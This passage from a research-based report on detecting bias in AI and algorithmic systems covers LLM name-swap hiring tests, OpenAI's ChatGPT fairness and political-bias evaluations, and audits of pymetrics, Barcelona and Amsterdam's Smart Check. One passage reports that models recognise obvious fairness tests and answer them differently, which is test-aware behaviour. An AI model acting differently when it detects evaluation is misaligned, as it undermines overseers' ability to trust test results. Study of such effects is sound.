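The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both include a version of Qwen3.5, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. Vohra and Ravikiran's result rules out an average gap of one point across their five models, but one of the five could still have such a gap. Their 12 profiles per area are also a much narrower sample of applicants than thousands of advertisements would produce. When they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that they could detect them, they reliably found the large ones but not the small ones, so they could have missed a small real disparity too.

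Other studies differ even on the direction of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one set of tests in which Black women received the least favourable advice, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which models favoured White women. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named CVs with nameless copies. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower whenever the CV had a name, whichever of three racial groups the name suggested. A Claude model scored some well-qualified applicants higher when their CVs had names, again regardless of group. Comparing Black and White names would correctly show no disparity from this effect, because it is the same for every group. But a tester who compared only one group's names with the nameless CV could mistake it for bias.

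Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers pose the question. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates gained about 0.11 places just by being listed first, an effect at least as large as the largest effect of race measured in those rankings. A tester who always listed the White applicant first would mistake this advantage for a racial preference.

Current models also recognise an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under names associated with four races, and the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the race comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the four applications differed in quality, as real ones do. It is unclear whether the models declare ties because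 they recognise the test or because the applications are identical, but either way such a test doesn't show how they rank real applicants.

Disguising the test makes pairing less efficient, because the tester must separate the effect of the name from real differences in quality. In the disguised hiring rankings, the first estimate of the Black–White gap could have been off by about 0.17 places in either direction. Adding 12,000 candidate slots reduced that margin to about 0.05 places.

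Together, the newer tests suggest that current models are unlikely to strongly prefer White or male names, at least in simple screening tasks. They do not settle whether the models have small preferences in either direction. An employer should test the model, instructions and format it plans to use, because finding no bias with one combination is weak evidence about another.

### What a name cannot carry

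A name gives limited information about a person's group. People also reveal their group through dialect, the schools and clubs they mention, the subjects they ask about and the way they write. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which nine models could infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of CVs with identifying details removed. Vohra and Ravikiran also cite the dialect research, for its finding that models respond more favourably to explicit mentions of race than to indirect cues. If so, tests that swap names may understate models' bias.

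Changing a message's dialect usually also changes how formal, clear or educated it seems, so any of these changes might cause a worse answer.

Controlled tests that hold the question fixed can also miss disparities that arise because groups ask about different subjects. Suppose a chatbot answers most medical questions well but answers questions about pregnancy poorly. Women will get worse medical help from it on average, because they ask about pregnancy more often. Yet a test that sends the same pregnancy question under the names Mary and John will find equally poor answers, and so no disparity.

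CV screening, loans and triage are obvious tasks to test for bias because they are high-stakes and attract legal scrutiny. But people also ask chatbots for many other things, and finding no bias in CV screening is weak evidence that there is none in bedtime stories or holiday plans.

Long conversations are even harder to test. Eloundou and colleagues explain that a tester can't just replay a chat under another name, because if the chatbot's first answer changes, the user might have written something different next. The tester can keep the original later messages, but they may no longer fit the new answers. Testing single messages instead will miss a small difference in tone that grows over twenty exchanges, however many messages the tester uses.

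### Replaying ChatGPT's real requests

In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues addressed the problem of choosing tasks by using real users' requests, taken from the opening messages of about 1.1 million stored chats.

The researchers could swap names cleanly because ChatGPT's memory feature can save a user's first name and supply it to the model in later chats. They had models answer the stored messages again with names that suggest a man or a woman, or an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White person. When they compared races, they kept the sex the same, comparing, for example, Black women's names with White women's.

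A second language model, GPT-4o, read the chats, which also kept them private from the researchers. It first sorted requests into 66 common tasks in nine broad areas, such as employment. It then compared pairs of answers in three ways.

The first comparison covered quality, such as accuracy and clarity. The researchers found no significant differences between sexes or races.

The second covered harmful stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. An answer about education for a woman and one about engineering for a man could reinforce a stereotype. The grader judged the answers without knowing which name had produced which, and the researchers then subtracted the reversed stereotypes to remove the effect of chance:

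net stereotype rate = (pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that reverse it) ÷ all pairs

If the name had no influence, the two counts would be about equal and the net rate would be close to zero. In an invented example, 150 of 10,000 pairs of stories fit a stereotype and 50 reverse it, which gives a net rate of 1%. Chance would typically move that rate by only about 0.14 percentage points, so the result is clear. If instead 110 pairs fit the stereotype and 100 reverse it, the net rate is 0.1%, which is smaller than the chance variation and can't be distinguished from zero. With a million pairs and the same proportions, chance would move the rate by only about 0.014 percentage points, and the effect would be clear.

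The third comparison looked for any systematic difference, harmful or not. The grader listed features that might differ, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The grader then labelled many chats for each remaining feature to find those whose rates differed significantly, and flagged any of these that might be harmful. Users with female names got slightly friendlier and simpler language on average. In stories, the main character tended to share the user's apparent sex, which some users might like.

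The rate of harmful gender stereotypes on random English requests was below 0.1% for every model. Stories had the highest rates of any task, and the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2% on them. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings for racial stereotypes were generally lower than those for gender stereotypes, but slightly higher in travel.

Before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger across four models and several tasks. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa a wrong answer about the ratio of adults to infants and Anthony a wrong answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The overall comparison is a useful check on the method because the grader found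 more bias where there was reason to expect it.

The grader is more reliable for some groups than for others. The researchers asked human raters to judge pairs from public chat collections and compared their verdicts with the grader's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. The low rates for racial stereotypes could therefore mean that the models rarely produce them, or that GPT-4o is poor at recognising them. The grader also tended to report differences in style that human raters did not see.

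### What the real requests contributed

Eloundou and colleagues needed real requests to estimate how common a problem is across the service, because that depends on the mix of tasks, and no tester can guess how often people ask for stories rather than CVs. They also needed the volume of real requests to measure rates below 0.1%.

Anyone with a few hundred story prompts and a list of names could have found the worst result, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories. If those stories fit a stereotype in 3% of pairs and reversed it in 1%, which would match the net rate, a test would need about 780 pairs by the formula for paired tests. Real requests helped by putting stories on a list of 66 tasks and showing that they stood out, though a developer looking for stereotypes in a chatbot would probably have tried fiction fairly soon.

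The study also did not measure how ChatGPT treats real women or real Black users. It was a controlled experiment in which the researchers paired real messages with assigned names and did not use actual users' gender or race. A developer can therefore test an unreleased model on last month's messages before anyone uses it. But like any other name test, the study misses disparities that arise from differences in what groups ask about and how they write.

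Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested only opening messages, mostly in English, and used names common in the United States and only two sexes. The 66 tasks cover about a third of requests. The other two thirds count towards the overall rate, but nobody has broken them down by task, so a badly affected task among them could go unnoticed. Outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers because the chats are private, but OpenAI did publish the instructions through which ChatGPT receives a user's name, so others can run the same kind of experiment on their own requests.

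The headline rate also depends on the denominator. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary for a general audience, reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of all cases and in less than 1% of the cases where the user's name made a difference. Both rates are low, but 0.1% of traffic is a lot of answers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI itself says that rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate even if no single user would notice them.

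OpenAI has made the method part of its standard evaluations and said it would use the results in decisions about releasing later models. More recently, it extended the idea to misbehaviour in general by replaying 1.3 million conversations, as described in the previous section, but it did not compare groups.

### Political bias in live traffic

OpenAI has applied a similar combination of designed tests and real traffic to political bias. A user's politics can show in the wording of a question, so swapping names would not test for this bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from angry liberal to angry conservative. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side,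 and refusing without good reason.

This modest test was enough to show that the models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and became moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. GPT-5, then new, scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors.

OpenAI then ran the same grader over a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. This estimate required real traffic because 500 questions written to provoke bias cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Most people are not asking about politics, and OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. The rate therefore does not show how often political answers are biased. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of political answers if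 1% of messages were political, but in 10% of them if only 0.1% were.

The post gives no sample size either. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers with none biased, and more if the grader found any bias.

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the estimate relies on OpenAI's own definition of bias and on a framework developed mainly for American English. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group that accuses ChatGPT of a leftist slant, rejected the company's assurances and cited several studies since GPT-5's release that it says show continuing bias. Both have an interest in their conclusions, political for the group and commercial for OpenAI. Even so, bias could be common in answers to contested political questions yet very rare across all of ChatGPT's traffic. Judging the complaint would require the rate of bias among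 political messages alone, separately for liberal and conservative users, which OpenAI's post does not provide.

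## Differences that an overall average hides

An overall rate can hide a disparity because the affected cases are a tiny part of the total, as political questions are in ChatGPT's traffic, or because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In both cases the disparity is already in the records, and may be large, but nobody sees it until they measure each job, task or place separately, which researchers call disaggregation. Small sets of records leave too few cases in each part to measure this way, which is the second meaning of the claim that bias shows only at scale.

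Suppose that a vendor's system screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fall well short of the four-fifths rule, and with a z of about 4.1 in each, the disparities are very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet when the jobs are combined, both groups pass 60% of the time. Even a million applications would not reveal the disparities to someone who looked only at the total, because more data would only make the estimates of those equal rates more precise.

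Dilution is probably more common than exact cancellation. For example, a vendor that screens applicants for ten jobs of equal size might pass 60% of both groups for nine of the jobs, but 60% of group A and only 30% of group B for the tenth. The combined rates are then 60% and 57%, an impact ratio of 0.95, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.5. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on algorithmic fairness, makes the general point that equal rates for a group do not imply equal rates for subsets of it.

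### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from the pymetrics study. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from randomly chosen past players. The model then recommends applicants who play more like the employees. On average, the models reject about 42% of applications, and a human is unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

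The pooled selection rates pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published an aggregate analysis with the same result. "We definitely didn't expect this," Bommasani told Stanford University (2026) about what the team found when it looked at each position separately:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
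|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so the 10.6% is a share of 772 positions, not all 1,746. The counts include a correction for testing many positions at once, which is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 on Asian applicants.

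The 25.9% is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position. The 25.9% also does not mean that the algorithms wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants. If the algorithms had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7% of all the applications they made. For Asian applicants, 29,320 more would have gone forward, or about 4%.

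Within the flagged positions, though, the disparities were wide. Those 11,513 applications are 29% of the roughly 40,000 that Black applicants sent to these positions, so the average gap there was 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap between Black and White applicants of less than six points.

Splitting the records by occupation was too coarse to reveal most of this. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. In management it was 0.87, with adverse impact in 5 of 34 positions. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a combined ratio below the threshold.

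In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, co-author Sarah Bana said the results showed no adverse impact overall because opposite disparities cancelled out. She gave the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said the team found roughly this pattern. The published counts look more like dilution, in which positions with little disparity mask those with more. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants and balanced those that disfavoured them, White applicants would have faced adverse impact in far more than the four positions reported. Milder differences in favour of Black applicants may still have offset some of the disparity against them.

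Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, points out that the researchers dispute the vendor's choice to pool employers and positions, not its arithmetic. The pooled rate describes the vendor's business, and no employer used it to make a decision. The researchers have the better argument, because an applicant applies for a particular job, and the federal guidelines also assess selection job by job.

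The study does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not determine how well the models predicted good employees, or whether an equally useful model with a smaller disparity was available. They also do not know what recruiters did with the recommendations.

### Models that had passed a test before launch

The result is more surprising because pymetrics tested every model for adverse impact before using it. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports an audit of this safeguard in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which it could not make conditional on the outcome. Each model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule for sex and race when tested on people whose group was known. If a model failed, pymetrics retrained it, and if no version passed, the company abandoned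 it. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by feeding the process deliberately skewed data, but failed.

The safeguard therefore worked as designed, but the test set was a random sample of people who had played the games in the past, not the people who would apply for the job. If a model rewards quick, risk-tolerant play, such play may be equally common among Black and White players in general but not among the Black and White applicants for one trading job in one city. The model would pass the test and still have a low impact ratio in use. Luck may also have contributed. When a developer keeps retraining until a model passes, some models will pass partly by chance, and these will tend to do worse on new people.

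Neither explanation is proven. Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence and guessed that the way people play acts as a proxy for race. Bana added that the employees the models learn to imitate may not be very diverse. But if the applicants did differ from the test sample, then averaging was only part of the problem, because breaking the pre-launch results into smaller groups would not have exposed a disparity among people the sample didn't include.

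### What splitting costs

Splitting four million applications by position leaves little data for each position. The average position received 2,404 applications, about 87 from people who reported being Black and 341 from people who reported being White. Suppose the true selection rates were 58.3% for White applicants and 46.6% for Black applicants, a gap of 11.7 percentage points that falls at the four-fifths line. With this many applicants, an observed gap must also reach about 11.7 points to be statistically significant, so a test would miss the disparity about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 4,900 applications for the position, according to the formula for statistical power, and correcting for many tests would require even more.

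Missing race data and the small number of applicants per position make disparities harder to detect to about the same degree. About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because pymetrics asked only if the employer allowed it. If everyone had answered and the mix of groups had been the same, the average position would have had about 216 Black and 850 White applicants. A test would then detect a disparity at the four-fifths line almost nine times out of ten.

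Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, since they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few answers. This is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, but less clear for the selection rates, which could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from people who don't. The study also applies an American rule and American racial categories to applicants worldwide, whose most common city is London, so many of the positions may fall outside American law.

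The averages also hide how unevenly applications were spread across positions. The 82 positions flagged for Black applicants received about 490 applications each from them, more than five times the average. That is why a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of the applications. Adverse impact may be more common in large positions, or it may be easier to detect there. Probably both are true, and many smaller positions have disparities that no test on their own records could confirm.

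This partly contradicts the claim that bias shows only at scale. Detecting a gap of 29 percentage points takes a little over 40 applicants per group, and an employer with a typical flagged position had far more than that. It could have found the disparity in its own records, without data from the other 155 employers. The combined data showed how common the problem was across the vendor's clients, which does require many positions to measure.

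### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Disaggregation still treats each application as a separate event. Other patterns appear only when someone links each person's applications across employers. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because pymetrics gave each applicant an ID. They counted how many people who had applied to several positions were turned down for all of them, an outcome they call systemic rejection.

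Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if employers decide independently, so the researchers needed a baseline. Under independence, the chance that one applicant is rejected everywhere is the product of the rejection rates of the positions:

chance of rejection from all k positions = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If every position independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the study's average, the chance of being rejected by all of them would be about 3% for someone with four applications and about one in 6,000 for someone with ten. The observed rates were 10% and 4%. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate and averages over applicants. It is somewhat higher than the simple calculation because some people apply mostly to strict positions, but the observed rate was still significantly above it at every number of applications.

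The figure for ten applications has attracted the most attention, but it is based on 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere. The result for four applications is much more reliable because almost 36,000 people made exactly four, and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation.

One reason for the repetition is that pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. If a person plays badly one afternoon, the same results count in every application they make to a pymetrics client for most of a year. In addition, 42 models served positions at more than one company, and a person who applies to two positions that use the same model gets the same score for both.

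The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them, so no one was rejected by every model. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulation limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

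It is hard to say how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants are weaker than others, and employers deciding independently would tend to reject the same ones. Suppose half of all applicants face a 64% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half face a 20% chance. The average is still about 42%, but the share rejected by all ten independent employers rises from one in 6,000 to about one in 170.

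The researchers try to answer this with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely followed the independence baseline. But the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make real employers agree. The comparison therefore can't separate the vendor's effect from that of applicants' quality, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of quality.

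No single employer could have seen the pattern, whatever its cause, because an employer knows whom it rejected but not whether other companies rejected the same people. Only the vendor held the combined records, and the researchers saw them because the vendor chose to share them.

### Five years of shortlists in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a system in which people make more of the decisions. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

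Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates at which analysts shortlisted them look less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
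| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the low-paid and part-time vacancies but worse in the others. The gap was also wider among candidates aged 46 to 55, with a ratio of 0.77, than among those under 26, with a ratio of 0.94.

Averaging only partly explains why the overall parity Galdón-Clavell reports conceals disparities. The choice of stage matters as much, because the parity is in who was hired and the disparities are in who was shortlisted. An overall shortlisting rate would have shown a gap between men and women without any splitting by salary. The hiring stage also has the weakest records, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect what employers decide after they receive a shortlist.

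The widest gap in shortlisting is between non-binary candidates and men. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 cases (3.5%), compared with 11.9% of cases for men, a ratio of 0.295. At the men's rate, about 34 of the 285 cases would have led to a shortlist, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the cases are independent. They may not be, because each case pairs a candidate with a vacancy, and the 285 could come from a few dozen candidates or fewer, each considered for several vacancies. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the result indicative. The dataset had half a million records but fewer than 300 for non-binary candidates, so even a large audit can have little data on a small group.

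The data contained no records of people aged 55 and over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either the service failed to reach them or someone removed them from the data. Splitting the data by group cannot reveal a group that is missing from it, and the auditors noticed the gap only because they compared the candidates with official labour statistics.

An average over several years can also hide change. The shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the gap in the other. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which narrows any gap measured in percentage points. If women's rate had stayed the same fraction of men's, the gap would have fallen to a little over 3 points. The rest of the narrowing came from a rise in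 that fraction, from roughly 0.70 to 0.87. The data cannot show whether analysts treated women more fairly or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

The data also cannot show who or what caused the disparities. A quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender, and none contain qualifications or experience. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they used these filters.

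### Whether enough splitting always finds something

A sceptic can object that anyone who divides data in enough ways will eventually find a disparity. When researchers run hundreds of tests, chance alone produces some statistically significant gaps, and the widest ones appear in small subgroups.

Even without the statistical correction, the pymetrics study suggests that splitting the data does not by itself explain the flagged positions. Black and Hispanic applicants made similar numbers of applications with race on record, about 155,000 and 133,000, and the researchers split both sets in the same way. If splitting alone produced the flags, the two groups should have had similar numbers of them. Before the correction, 136 positions were flagged for Black applicants and 46 for Hispanic applicants. After it, 82 and 6 remained. The correction left most of the flags for Black applicants and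 removed most of those for Hispanic applicants, as one would expect if the disparities affecting Black applicants were mostly real.

The objection has more force when researchers subdivide the groups themselves. The impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and adding groups makes it more likely that one has a high rate by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on them, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. But the algorithms recommended Black women slightly more often than Black applicants overall (53.0% against 52.5%), so at least part of the increase must come from comparison with a higher top rate rather than from worse treatment.

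It also matters who chooses the split, and when. Positions are a natural unit because employers define them and fill them one at a time, and the researchers could not redraw them to get a better result. Salary bands are more arbitrary. The middle band in Barcelona has a ratio of 0.786 and the top band 0.829, so moving the boundary between them might put both on the same side of 0.8. The difference between men and women in these bands is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the claim that only one band shows adverse impact may depend on where the boundary was drawn.

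Splitting an average into smaller groups can also make a disparity disappear or reverse. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes the best-known case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments the paper shows. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

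The Berkeley figures are evidence against the suspicion that departments preferred men, because each department made its own decisions. Comparing people within each part of an organisation would be a mistake if the organisation itself decided which part each person ended up in. In Barcelona, analysts matched candidates to vacancies, and the vacancies for which they considered women paid €1,147 a year less on average than those for which they considered men. The vacancies for women paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. If analysts steer women towards lower-paid work, comparing women with men within each salary band hides the steering, and the difference shows only when the bands are combined.

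## Differences that arise only in live use

Breaking an average down by group can reveal only disparities already in the records. Other disparities arise only when real people use a system, so a test set of any size will not contain them.

This can happen even if the model never changes. In an invented example, a city uses a model to flag benefit applications that look wrong. The model mistakenly flags 5% of simple applications and 20% of complex ones, whoever sends them. In the test data, women and men both file half of each kind, so they face the same risk:

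50% × 5% + 50% × 20% = 12.5%

After launch, 80% of women's applications turn out to be complex, perhaps because a new rule has made more single parents eligible. Men still file half of each kind and face a risk of 12.5%, but the risk for women rises:

20% × 5% + 80% × 20% = 17%

Testing a million more applications with the old mix would only have given a more precise estimate of the 12.5%. Once the mix has changed, the city needs about 970 applications from each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

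A careful tester could still have foreseen the risk of a disparity, because the model made four times as many mistakes on complex applications in testing, and any group that files more of them will fare worse. But the tester would not have known how many each group would file. A city that has processed applications for years can estimate this from its archive, while a company launching a new kind of service can only guess.

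### How a disparity can develop after launch

The mix of cases can change for many reasons. In hiring, Galdón-Clavell lists changes in who applies, the labour market, staff habits and the software itself. Engineers call such changes drift, and any of them could have helped to narrow the gap between men and women in Barcelona between 2017 and 2022.

People may also change their behaviour because they know that an AI system will assess them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, in which using AI changed the mix of men and women among potential hires. In some cases the share of women among the top applicants more than doubled. Part of the change came from applicants and part from employers. A test on a fixed set of CVs would miss the applicants' part, because the set contains only people who have already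 applied. The experiments also show that live use can shrink a disparity as well as create one.

People who use a system's output can add a disparity of their own. Suppose a model flags 20% of applications from each of two groups, and staff then dismiss half of the flags in one group but only 30% in the other. The city then investigates 10% of the first group and 14% of the second, although the model flagged both at the same rate. In Barcelona, where a single analyst handles each vacancy, Galdón-Clavell found no standard terminology for the searches and no record of the terms analysts chose. Someone who tested only the search software would learn little about whom such a service puts forward.

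Past decisions can also feed back into later ones. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups contain a serious error, and investigators check 30% of group A's applications and 10% of group B's, picked at random. They will find errors in 3% of all group A's applications and 1% of all group B's. If a developer trains a model on these records and treats every unchecked application as sound, the model will predict an error rate three times as high for group A. If those predictions are used to assign investigators, more will be sent to group A, and their findings will seem to confirm the prediction.

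Training only on the applications that investigators checked avoids this mistake, because in each group 10% of those contain errors. It does not help if investigators judge one group more harshly, or if they check one group at random and the other only on strong suspicion. Checking a random sample of all applications is a better safeguard, because it also reveals the error rate among applications the model would not have flagged.

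### Amsterdam's Smart Check before launch

Smart Check, the Amsterdam welfare model discussed earlier, is an unusually well documented case of a disparity that changed in live use. The city began designing it in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

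Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which is designed to let staff see how each characteristic affects the score. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee then checked whether the flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

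The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found two problems with this data. The labels depended on subjective judgement, as the city admitted. Also, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people under the old process.

A mismatch of that size can greatly increase the number of mistaken flags. Take an invented model that flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that do not. Among 1,000 applications of which half deserve investigation, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 mistaken ones. If only 7% deserve it, the same model makes 56 correct flags and 186 mistaken ones. The share of flags that are mistaken rises from 20% to 77%. (The 7% in Amsterdam is what caseworkers flagged, which may differ from what deserved investigation.)

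The city's consequence-free trial on applications from 2021 and 2022 showed other gaps besides the one of about 30% between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes for comparison, which few organisations do, and found that they had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model had therefore not simply copied the caseworkers' pattern of mistakes.

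### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to remove the nationality gap by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the standard formula:

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

An invented set of 1,000 past investigations includes 500 of Western nationals, 200 of them labelled "suspicious", and 500 of non-Western nationals, 300 of them labelled "suspicious". If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 250 suspicious cases. Each suspicious non-Western case therefore gets a weight of 250 ÷ 300, or 0.83, and each suspicious Western case gets 250 ÷ 200, or 1.25. For cases without the label, the two weights are reversed. The model then learns from weighted data in which the label is equally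 common in both groups. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Nobody tried to correct the other gaps, and men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

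Reweighting moves errors between groups as well as removing them. Ionescu and colleagues showed this on 3,000 simulated datasets for each combination of group size and base rate they tried. A model had to predict who would experience an unspecified event, whose chance depended on a person's group and three other invented variables. The effect was largest when the event was more common in a minority group, at 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting narrowed the gap in how often the model missed real cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group. The model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of that group, and its overall accuracy barely changed. The pattern held for six kinds of model.

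The researchers were mainly concerned with medicine, where a missed case can harm a patient. In Amsterdam a missed case spared an applicant an investigation, so these results do not carry over directly. They do show why error rates that are equal on one set of applications may not stay equal on the next. The correction reduces flags for one group and increases them for the other by an amount that suits the first set, which may be too much or too little for new applicants.

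### The live pilot

In 2023 the city put the reweighted model into live use. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, though the city's pages give April as the start. The disparities reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a comparison the city had not made.

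Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam describes an official evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and barely changed the chance of finding an application that deserved one. The Lighthouse Reports account seems more reliable because it is based on outcome counts that the city supplied, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

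In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias".

### Whether the reversals could be chance

The pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Whether that is enough to rule out chance depends on how many came from women and how often the model wrongly flagged men. If half came from each sex, the standard test gives these results:

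| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.4 |
| 15% | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 2.8 |

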